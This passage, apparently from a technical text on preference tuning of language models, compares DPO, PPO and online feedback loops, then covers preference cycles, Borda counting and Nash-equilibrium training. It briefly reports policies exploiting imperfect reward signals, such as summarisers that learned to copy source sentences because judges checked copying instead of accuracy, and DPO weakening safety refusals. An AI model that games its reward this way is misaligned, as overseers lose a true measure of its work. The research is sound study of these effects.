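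The KL penalty also works differently in PPO, which applies it to the answers the policy itself writes. In the displacement example, the policy that gives the washer answer 94% of the time is 0.83 nats from the reference, and the policy that gives the valve answer 55% of the time is 0.10 nats away. PPO would penalise the first far more heavily, but DPO gives both the same loss because its $\beta$ acts only through the two answers in the pair.

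In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the methods on the same data and pretrained models. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise forum posts, then tested it on both forum posts and news articles. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred Llama's summaries to the reference summaries.

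| Training on forum posts | Forum posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| Imitation, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO over-specialises in its training material. The gap between its two scores is large, but its result on news is within two points of the others, so specialising did little harm there. PPO finished below its starting point on forum posts, which the researchers attribute partly to unstable training, so their experiment is a poor test of what a well-tuned PPO can do. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, PPO with a suitable reward model roughly matched DPO.

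DPO made OLMo-3-7B less safe in one test. After the model had been trained to imitate a stronger model's safe answers, 95.6% of its responses to requests about violence were safe. Adding DPO lowered this to 63.1%, while adding KTO or ORPO left it above 95%. The drop resembles the lost refusals in the experiments by Razin and colleagues, and displacement is one possible cause. DPO did not cause a similar drop with Llama-3.1-8B.

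Across these tests, the choice of training data mattered more than the choice of loss. Karouzos and colleagues made new pairs from news articles, with a stronger model's summary as the winner and the original summary as the loser. Using these pairs for both imitation and DPO raised the win rate on news from 58.1% to 78.5%, and using a tenth of them raised it almost as much. Imitating the stronger model's summaries without any preference training raised it to 83.4%. However, the summaries became much more alike. About 10% followed a stock pattern beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human-written ones, and the automatic judge did not lower their scores.

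## Fresh comparisons or a fixed dataset

Verdicts on a fixed set of answers can go out of date as the policy changes. Having judges compare the policy's latest answers adds new information. It is less clear why scoring new answers with a reward model trained on the old verdicts should help, and most of the recent dispute is about that.

### Asking people throughout training

In their 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side:

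1. The policy acted in the simulation, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more reward from the reward model.
2. The software picked pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and sent them to a person to compare.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, and its latest weights went back to the first process.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on the Atari games were more mixed, with 5,500 comparisons per game. The rate of comparisons fell in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so the second hour of training had as many as the third and fourth combined. This schedule gave the reward model a good start but still let it adapt to new behaviour.

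The researchers tested whether the later questions mattered by asking every question at the beginning. The policy performed poorly, and human error can't explain this because a simulated judge always preferred the clip with more true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, probably because a beginner's clips show many missed balls and few winning shots.

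These policies started from random behaviour, so the early clips looked nothing like the later ones. A pretrained language model already writes sensible text, so it needs to change less.

### Summaries and style

Ziegler and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. If $N_0$ is the number of labels before policy training begins, $N$ the final number and $t$ the fraction of training completed, their schedule required

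$$N_0 + (N - N_0)\big(1 - (1-t)^2\big)$$

labels by that point. Three quarters of the later labels therefore had to arrive in the first half of training, and the software paused training if they fell behind. At each of the 19 retrainings, the reward model started again from the pretrained language model and made one pass through every label collected so far. In the offline version, all the labels described the original model's outputs.

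| Task | Labels | Share of cases in which judges preferred the online version |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continuing a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarising forum posts (TL;DR) | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarising news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for the forum posts, but its detailed results give 64%. Either figure comes from a single pair of training runs. On the same posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, so luck in training can easily shift such a result by ten points. Still, the results on the two summary tasks agree. For the style tasks, the researchers suggest that fresh labels made no difference because those tasks needed so few labels.

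The online summarisers had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time for forum posts and 98% of the time for news. Judges preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries 55% of the time for posts and 60% for articles.

A model can easily produce accurate summaries by copying from the source. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of one and 29 of the other contained only statements that the source supported. They had told the judges to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, and a judge in a hurry can check for copied sentences much faster than for errors. They also say that online data collection made quality control harder, which is partly why they missed the problem. Fresh comparisons keep a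 reward model in line with its judges' current choices, including any shortcuts the judges take.

### Weekly rounds

Anthropic's first large experiment with chatbots replaced the continuous stream with batches. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated the models roughly once a week for about five weeks. In each round they trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers talk to it and compare its answers. They then mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new reward model and policy. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike, they gave the crowdworkers several versions at once to keep the data varied.

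Crowdworkers preferred the resulting policies, but these had also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. To rule out both explanations, the researchers trained two policies with identical settings, each on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. One dataset came entirely from the original model. In the other, a third of the comparisons came from the original model, a third from best-of-n selection (usually the best of 16 answers) and a third from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

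This is good evidence that comparing better answers is more useful than comparing the same number of ordinary ones. It is weaker evidence for weekly rounds, because best-of-n selection supplied as much of the mixture as the rounds did. Bai and colleagues also warn that the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and that the crowdworkers' work probably improved.

The final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of held-out pairs from the original model, 70% of those from best-of-n selection and 67% of those from the weekly policies. It had trained on all three kinds, so outdated training data alone doesn't explain the decline. The researchers conclude that better answers are harder to tell apart. If every pair in a group had the same gap in score and the reward model always ranked it correctly, the Bradley-Terry model would put that gap at 1.05 for the original model's pairs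 and 0.71 for the weekly policies' pairs. Comparisons from later rounds are therefore less decisive, but they cover the kind of answer the policy now gives.

### Llama 2 and an open recipe

Meta organised Llama 2's training in a similar way, according to Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*. Its developers added new comparisons to an existing collection, varied the sampling temperature so that the two candidates would differ, and trained with a mixture of best-of-n distillation and PPO. Neither Meta nor Anthropic had fully published its data and training details, so Dong and colleagues wrote a recipe that others could reproduce, using DPO and an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B:

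1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 20,000 new prompts, at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.7.
2. A reward model ranks the answers, and the software pairs the best with the worst. It drops the pair if the two are identical.
3. The new pairs join those from earlier rounds, and the policy trains on the whole collection twice. The reference is always the original instruction-tuned model.
4. The process repeats, for three rounds in all.

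Each round continues from the latest weights instead of starting again, which halved the training time with no visible loss of quality. (Whether to reset the reference, and how much old data to keep, come later, with the effects of many rounds.)

The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 10.2% before preference training, 22.5% after offline DPO and 31.3% after the three rounds. On Arena-Hard the scores were 5.6%, 22.4% and 29.1%. The three-round model's leads over offline DPO are larger than the 3 to 4 points that a change of random seed can produce. However, the two models scored within 1.4 points of each other on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, so the advantage of the three rounds was mostly in conversation.

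A theorem by Xiong and colleagues (2023), restated by Dong and colleagues, helps to justify working in rounds. It concerns a pair of policies. One gives the best answers it can on current evidence, and the other stays fairly close to it but explores answers that differ from the first's in ways past comparisons haven't covered. If scores depend on $d$ known features, the best policy found comes within $\epsilon$ of the ideal after about $d$ rounds of $d/\epsilon^2$ comparisons each, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many comparisons per round but no more rounds. This suggests that a developer can collect large batches with long gaps between them, as long as each batch includes exploratory answers. The recipe only approximates the exploring policy, by pairing the best of several answers with the worst.

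### New answers, old verdicts

A reward model trained beforehand on public datasets judged all the answers in the three rounds of *RLHF Workflow*. Online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, also trains on the current policy's answers, with a language model as the judge. Dong and colleagues cite their experiments as extensive evidence that such training improves on several offline losses.

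An outside judge can explain gains like these, because it may add information missing from the original comparisons. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) makes the same point about reward models trained on extra public data. It is harder to explain why the gains persist when the reward model is trained on exactly the same comparisons as the offline policy, since scoring new samples then adds no human judgment.

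Tang and colleagues studied this case by relabelling four public datasets with a gold reward model of 11 billion parameters. They trained the offline policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they first trained a preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label the policy's new answers. They trained both policies with the IPO loss, and the policies and the preference model each had 770 million parameters. Both policies eventually overoptimised, but the online one generally won more often at any given KL distance from its starting point, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets.

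The researchers then tested five explanations:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement |
| The offline answers are too poor | Take both answers in each pair from the final online policy | Win rate stays low |
| A preference model ranks pairs more accurately than a policy does | Compare offline policies' ranking accuracy with their win rates | The preference model is more accurate, but accuracy doesn't predict win rate |
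| Losses that contrast two answers are at fault | Only imitate the winner | The gap remains on two of three datasets |
| The policies are too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrows slowly |

In the first test, replaying the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the network goes through the same updates. Shuffling the pairs changes only their order, but it removes most of the advantage. So it matters that the policy trains on answers similar to those it would give at that point in training.

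The match doesn't have to be exact. Shuffling the answers a little didn't hurt performance, which fell only when they were far out of place. This supports semi-online training in batches.

Variety explained more of the gap in some cases. With the dataset of chatbot conversations, or with the loss that only trains the model to imitate winners, training on shuffled pairs worked almost as well as online training. Larger policies also gained more from shuffled pairs on two of three datasets, so variety may explain more of the gap in today's much larger models than it did here. Online training would still be needed to produce the pairs.

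Taking at least one answer in each pair from the starting policy was the only change to the offline data that helped consistently. Pairs from much better policies were less useful. Under IPO's theory, a trained policy should improve on whichever policy supplied the answers, but the policies trained on these pairs ended up far worse than the ones that supplied them. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because it assumes every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the dataset.

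The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while the online policies ranked fewer than half correctly. The online policies still wrote better answers.

### Why a separate reward model might help

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) begin *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* by proving that DPO and reward-model training are equivalent, so there should be no gap. The proof holds for any number of comparisons, however few of the possible answers they cover, as long as the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of score functions and training finds the exact optimum. With a reference policy, the network must also be able to represent the best policy.

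They then tested whether the gap would remain in an experiment designed to remove it. They trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts, using DPO for both the online and offline versions. The policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint and the same comparisons. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a pair. GPT-4o judged the online version better after the same number of updates. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, again without new human data.

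Having more samples didn't explain this, since nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the win rate. Online training still improved on offline DPO when all the comparisons came from the starting policy's own summaries, so the reward model didn't need more varied data than the policy.

The explanation that held up in their tests is a generation-verification gap. A reward model only has to learn what makes a summary good, while DPO has to express the same preference through the probability of every token. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out choices better than a policy used as a scorer, and more accurate scorers were also better at picking the best of many summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as those of the same size, which suggests that judging is simple here.

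On this account, reinforcement learning searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. The proof that the two methods are equivalent doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't account for neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions first. The two-token example of Shi and colleagues shows a similar advantage for reinforcement learning.

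This is compatible with the finding by Tang and colleagues that accuracy didn't predict win rate. They tested whether a policy that ranks pairs accurately also writes well, whereas Swamy and colleagues tested whether a scorer that ranks pairs accurately can select good answers it didn't write. An accurate scorer can therefore be useful for training even if an accurate policy doesn't write good answers. Swamy and colleagues' evidence still comes mainly from one fairly simple task, and the advantage should shrink where judging an answer is as hard as producing it.

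### Distilling the reward model

If the separate reward model does much of the work, a developer might pass on what it has learned without generating new answers. Zhang and colleagues do this in two steps. They train a reward model on the fixed dataset and use it to estimate $\hat p$, the probability that each recorded winner would beat the loser. They then train the policy with a version of the DPO loss that has a softer target:

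$$-q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big), \qquad q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

Here $m$ is the policy's own predicted margin, $\beta(\ell^+ - \ell^-)$, and $\alpha$ sets how far to trust the original verdict. With $\alpha = 1$ the loss is ordinary DPO, which keeps widening the margin indefinitely. Suppose the reward model gives the valve answer a 73% chance of beating the sponge answer, and $\alpha = 0.25$. The target $q$ is then 0.80, and the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.37.

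They compared this method with DPO and with three rounds of iterative DPO, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a gold reward model as judge. They also randomly reversed some of the labels to see how bad data affects each method. The table gives average win rates against the starting model and against the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Method | Clean labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed | Training time |
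|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| Distilled preferences | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% | |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% | |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours (all rounds) |

With clean labels, the third round of iterative DPO was nearly 5 points ahead of distillation, though the researchers call the two methods' results comparable. Distillation closed about half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO, with 42% less training time than iterative DPO. Iterative DPO needed all three rounds to overtake DPO, since each round used only a third of the prompts.

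With 45% of the labels reversed, every further round made the policy worse. The reward model had learned almost nothing reliable, but its scores were still used to choose a best and a worst answer each time, and DPO treated those choices as certain. The distilled version did better because its soft targets could reflect the reward model's uncertainty. Generating fresh answers is therefore not worthwhile until the reward model is reasonably accurate.

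Distillation had only a small benefit over DPO on larger models. With Llama-3-8B, it reached a length-corrected win rate of 19.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.2% for DPO, a difference well within the variation between random seeds.

### The coverage argument

Another explanation concerns which answers the comparisons include. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that produced the dataset's answers. The *coverage* of a policy $\pi$ depends on the largest ratio

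$$C(\pi) = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

A small $C(\pi)$ means good coverage. If a reward model has an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the dataset's kind of answer, its average squared error on the policy's answers is at most $C(\pi)\,\varepsilon$, because no answer becomes more than $C(\pi)$ times as common. (Coverability, in the guarantee for XPO, uses the most favourable $\mu$ that could exist. Coverage uses the one that the dataset actually has.)

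Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs a moderate $C(\pi)$ only for policies near the reference. If the reward model's scores span a range $R$, a policy whose KL distance exceeds $R/\beta$ has a penalty larger than any gain in score it could make. Such a policy does worse than the untrained reference, so maximising the penalised score would not lead to it. DPO's loss involves only the answers in the dataset, so it does not rule out distant policies in this way, and DPO needs a moderate $C(\pi)$ for every policy that training could produce. Swamy and colleagues credit the proof that DPO and IPO need this stronger condition to Song and colleagues (2024).

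To see the difference, suppose the dripping-tap example has a fourth answer, D, which suggests hitting the tap with a hammer. The reference gives D a probability of 1% and the other three answers 33% each. If the dataset's only pair for this prompt is drawn from the reference, there is a 98% chance that the pair doesn't include D. In that case, as with displacement, the DPO loss on the pair doesn't stop D from rising to 90%.

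Suppose that a reward model was trained without D and mistakenly gives it a score of 1, as high as the valve answer. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal update raises D only from 1% to 2%, and D would need a score of 4.9 to reach 50%. D's low probability under the reference policy limits the effect of the error, but this limit weakens as $\beta$ shrinks. At $\beta = 0.1$, a score of 1.35 is enough to bring D to 50%. A developer who wants the policy to move far from the reference policy therefore needs fresh verdicts as well as fresh samples.

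Real policies do move a long way by this measure. Dong and colleagues note that in Anthropic's experiments, the trained policy's answers became on average more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times as probable as they were under the original model. No dataset drawn from the original model would be likely to contain them. But a 250-token answer reaches this ratio if each token becomes only about 10% more probable, and the result may read much like the original. Coverage of exact answers is therefore a pessimistic test for long texts. In practice, it matters whether the reward model can generalise from similar answers.

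Coverage also doesn't explain the whole gap. Swamy and colleagues note that adding a KL penalty on the policy's own samples to DPO narrows the gap without closing it, and that SimPO does well without any reference policy. In their own experiment, online training still did better than offline training when both used the same form of regularisation. The shuffled replay by Tang and colleagues also suggests that coverage isn't the full explanation, since it contained all the answers the online policy produced.

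### When a fixed dataset is enough

In theory, a fixed dataset suffices if it covers every answer that the policy might come to favour, the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, the network can represent the ideal policy, and training finds that policy. No real dataset meets these conditions, but some come close enough to work.

A fixed dataset can work well when the preference is easy to recognise and requires only a small change in the policy. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, which met both conditions, 5,000 comparisons of the original model's outputs did as well as 5,000 collected during training. It also helps if the answers come from the starting policy or a similar one, as in the experiments by Tang and colleagues. The same dataset may therefore be less suitable for another developer's model.

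A larger dataset can partly make up for a lack of fresh comparisons. In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO on public datasets of different sizes, then added pairs of the model's own answers judged by PairRM. They tested the resulting models on a version of Arena-Hard in which GPT-4o compared their answers with GPT-3.5's.

| Training data | Win rate |
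|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.8% |
| 10,000 fixed pairs | 12.7% |
| 100,000 fixed pairs | 14.9% |
| 10,000 fixed pairs, then 5,000 fresh ones | 13.4% |
| 10,000 fixed pairs, then 10,000 fresh ones | 14.6% |

Adding 10,000 fresh pairs had about the same effect as adding 90,000 fixed ones. The larger fixed dataset was slightly ahead on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, with an average of 56.0 against 55.3. These small differences suggest that a developer with access to a large, varied public dataset can get much of the benefit without running a loop. Yu and colleagues found that performance soon levelled off when they trained for longer on the same small dataset, and that only more data raised the level.

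### Labels, generation and delay

The cost of collecting fresh comparisons depends on what people are comparing. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, a person took three to five seconds to compare two clips. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. Because computing already cost nearly as much, they concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would gain little. Comparing two long chatbot answers takes a lot of reading, so each comparison costs more.

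Using a reward model as the judge removes most of that expense, but generating the answers still takes time and compute. The recipe in *RLHF Workflow* generates 320,000 answers per round, or 960,000 in all, to produce at most 60,000 pairs. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, three rounds took 2.9 times as long as offline DPO, partly because of the time spent generating and scoring new answers. Slow generation can also raise the cost of human labels. Anthropic's crowdworkers waited longer for answers when the system was choosing the best of several, and Bai and colleagues increased their pay to compensate.

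Ziegler and colleagues' main complaint about continuous collection was delay. Their software kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for the labellers so that training wouldn't stall. A bug in data collection, reward-model training or policy training could stop all three. By the time the researchers identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's work.

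They recommended working in rounds, in which developers collect a batch of comparisons, train the reward model on it, and then train the policy with the reward model frozen. This leaves time to check the labels and test each part separately. The reward model becomes more outdated as the policy trains, so the right length for a round depends on how quickly the policy's answers change. A developer can measure how outdated the reward model is by having people judge a small sample of the latest answers and checking how often the model's scores match their judgments.

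## Learning when preferences do not form a single ranking

Fresh comparisons can't rescue a reward model if no set of scores fits the judges' choices. This can happen even when every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people rank the answers to the dripping-tap question:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the water off | Valve | Sponge | Washers |
| Can't reach the valve, wants to sleep | Sponge | Washers | Valve |
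| Wants to repair the tap | Washers | Valve | Sponge |

Two of the three prefer the valve answer to the sponge answer, two prefer sponge to washers, and two prefer washers to valve. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who analysed the problem in elections.

No three scores can match these majorities, because the valve answer would have to score higher than itself. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although each vote was two to one.

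*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores can represent the majority's preferences only if there are no such cycles. If three judges each rank three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cycle. Thirty answers contain 4,060 sets of three, so there are many more chances for a cycle. With at least three judges, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This last result assumes random rankings, but real judges agree on a great deal, such as that advice is better than gibberish.

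### How common cycles are

Evidence on whether people's preferences form cycles is mostly indirect. A cycle needs at least three answers to the same prompt, and many preference datasets have only two. InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine answers at once, but a ranking can't contain a cycle, even if the same person's separate pairwise choices would.

*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. When one model beat a second and the second beat a third, the Bradley-Terry ranking kept that order in 77% of cases. The other 23% aren't all cycles, because a ranking can also contradict a majority when there are few votes. Comparing whole models is also different from comparing single answers. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), which covers elections, games and ratings of jokes, notes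 that large departures from a single order are rare in practice.

Model judges are easier to test. A judge that chose at random in every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found much lower rates, from 0.8% to 4.1%, when models judged summaries. But between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, and for the worst document one judge produced cycles in 30% of triples, which is above the rate for random choice.

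Random error could explain many of these cycles. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites research showing that cycles are more common between items of similar quality, where errors are most likely. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles as a sign of unreliable verdicts and filters them out before training, but acknowledges that this discards valid information if the cycles are genuine.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports patterns that random error around one ranking can't explain. Seven open-weight models repeatedly compared every pair in sets of 50 items. If each item had one score and every choice added only independent noise, then whenever A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than such noise could explain, even when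 the wording and order were fixed. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose hitting a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete.

A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. Human answers to the same dilemmas required the equivalent of 2.6 rankings. Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models may hold more than one set of preferences. However, OLMo 3 7B required 4.9 rankings when asked which US city has more people, even though there is only one correct order. The mixture can evidently describe systematic mistakes as well as values.

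A *general preference model* reads the prompt and both answers together and predicts which answer will win, instead of scoring each one separately, so it can represent a cycle. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained one on the same data and starting model as a Bradley-Terry reward model. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 94.8% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, compared with 87.8% for the reward model, while the two were within 2 points of each other on the other three categories. The result is a good reason to use a general preference model as a judge, but it isn't evidence of cycles, since right and wrong solutions have an obvious order. The benefit may come from seeing both solutions at once. To test whether its model could learn cycles, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) had to construct them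 by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness from one pair to the next.

### What a single score does with a split vote

Disagreement affects training even when there is no cycle. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge was. They prove that when hidden context is present, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other candidates. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

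The result can contradict the majority. Suppose that three judges rank the tap answers valve, sponge, washers, and two rank them sponge, washers, valve.

| Answer | Against valve | Against sponge | Against washers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sponge | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Washers | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The valve answer beats each rival by three votes to two, yet the sponge answer gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to the washer answer. The best-fitting scores predict that the sponge answer beats the valve answer 58% of the time, but it actually does so 40% of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulated this pattern of votes, and RLHF gave almost all the probability to the answer in the sponge's position.

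The winner also depends on which answers the developer compares. In this example, the sponge answer comes first only if the washer answer makes up more than a fifth of the candidates. If all three start equally common, one ideal update at $\beta = 1$ cuts the washer answer's share to 11%. A reward model retrained on the new policy's answers would then rank the valve answer first, even though the judges' preferences had not changed.

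Adding paraphrases of one answer can have the same effect, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the developer has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates. Another option is to take the majority vote on each pair before training. This ranks answers by the number of pairwise votes they win, which favours the valve answer here. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a proof that ordinary RLHF selects the majority winner if a single judge labels each comparison.

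Borda count has the virtue of favouring answers most people find acceptable over those that divide them. But like any method based on votes alone, it can't measure how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, so training removes the information even from answers given to students who need it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover an answer's average benefit from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

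### Modelling the disagreement

A developer can train a separate reward model for each group of judges, then show a user several answers, choose the model that best matches the user's stated preferences, or write a compromise. If nobody recorded the groups, the comparisons may not reveal them. When votes are anonymous, an even split on a pair could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps feel strongly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that developers can't identify hidden types of judge from pairwise votes and need rankings of three or more answers. Halpern and colleagues, however, find that two comparisons from each person are enough under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. A developer should therefore at least record which votes came from the same person.

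The other reply is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that A beats B is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s$ marks an answer that judges value very differently. This version still can't represent a cycle, since the answer with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

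They tested the idea on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They hid which criterion each annotator had used, then counted how often each scorer preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into misbehaving. An ordinary reward model did so 25.1% of the time. A scorer that predicted a full distribution of scores did so 32.1% of the time when they used its mean, but only 13.4% when they used the bottom 1% of the distribution, which penalises answers that at least one group would strongly dislike. The distributional scorer judged helpfulness with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. They didn't train a policy with any of these scorers.

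### A policy that no other policy beats

A more radical approach replaces scores with a *preference matrix*, which lists the probability that each answer beats each other answer. The goal becomes finding a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Researchers call this *Nash learning from human feedback* because the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player in a game can do better by changing strategy alone.

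The two players are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, which each answer the same prompt. The first tries to maximise the following quantity and the second to minimise it:

$$P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The game therefore rewards each player for winning and penalizes it for moving away from the reference. Ye and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy.

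We can work out the equilibrium for the symmetric cycle, first without the penalty. Suppose the opponent gives the valve, sponge and washer answers with probabilities $v$, $s$ and $w$. A policy that always gives one answer then wins with these probabilities:

- **Valve:** $\tfrac12 + \tfrac16(s - w)$
- **Sponge:** $\tfrac12 + \tfrac16(w - v)$
- **Washers:** $\tfrac12 + \tfrac16(v - s)$

For none of these to exceed one half, we need $s \le w$, $w \le v$ and $v \le s$, so $s$, $w$ and $v$ must all equal one third. As in rock-paper-scissors, any policy that always gives the same answer can be beaten by some rival, in this case two times in three.

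With the penalty, each player faces the familiar problem of maximising a score minus a KL penalty, where an answer's score is now its chance of beating the opponent. Since the opponent has the same policy, the equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,P(y \text{ beats } \pi^*)/\beta}$$

With a uniform reference, the equilibrium is still one third for each answer. If the reference gives the valve answer 60% and the others 20% each, the equilibrium at $\beta = 0.1$ is about 47% valve, 17% sponge and 35% washers.

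In the five-judge example, the valve answer beats both rivals, so without a penalty the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. Liu and colleagues prove that, assuming no ties, the equilibrium mixes answers only if no answer beats all the others by a majority, and that it then mixes at least three.

### Iterative Nash policy optimisation

Nobody can write out a preference matrix for every possible answer, so practical methods approach the equilibrium through self-play. The obvious approach is to train the best reply to the current policy and repeat, but in a cycle this can chase from washers to sponge to valve and back again. *Iterative Nash policy optimisation* (INPO), which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of that name, takes smaller steps:

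1. Start with the reference policy.
2. The current policy $\pi_t$ writes two answers to each prompt.
3. A judge picks the winner, $y^+$, and the loser, $y^-$.
4. The next policy is the one that minimises the loss below.
5. Return to step 2, and keep the last policy.

The loss measures change from an anchor $\nu_t$, a blend of the reference and the current policy that is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\eta}\,\pi_t^{\,1-\beta/\eta}$. For one comparison, it is

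$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\nu_t(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\nu_t(y^-)} - \frac{1}{2\eta}\right)^2$$

Here $\eta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the current policy, so a larger $\eta$ means smaller steps. If $\eta = \beta$, the anchor is the reference, and the loss becomes the IPO loss. When the loss is averaged over many votes, its ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability under the anchor by $e^{P(y \text{ beats } \pi_t)/\eta}$. Single votes are enough because both answers come from $\pi_t$, so the judge never has to estimate an answer's overall win rate.

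In the symmetric cycle with a uniform reference, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.2$, suppose the current policy gives valve a probability of 60% and sponge and washers 20% each. Against that policy, valve wins 50% of the time, sponge 43% and washers 57%. One ideal update changes the probabilities to 45% for valve, 19% for sponge and 36% for washers. After four updates, they are 28%, 35% and 37%, close to the equilibrium.

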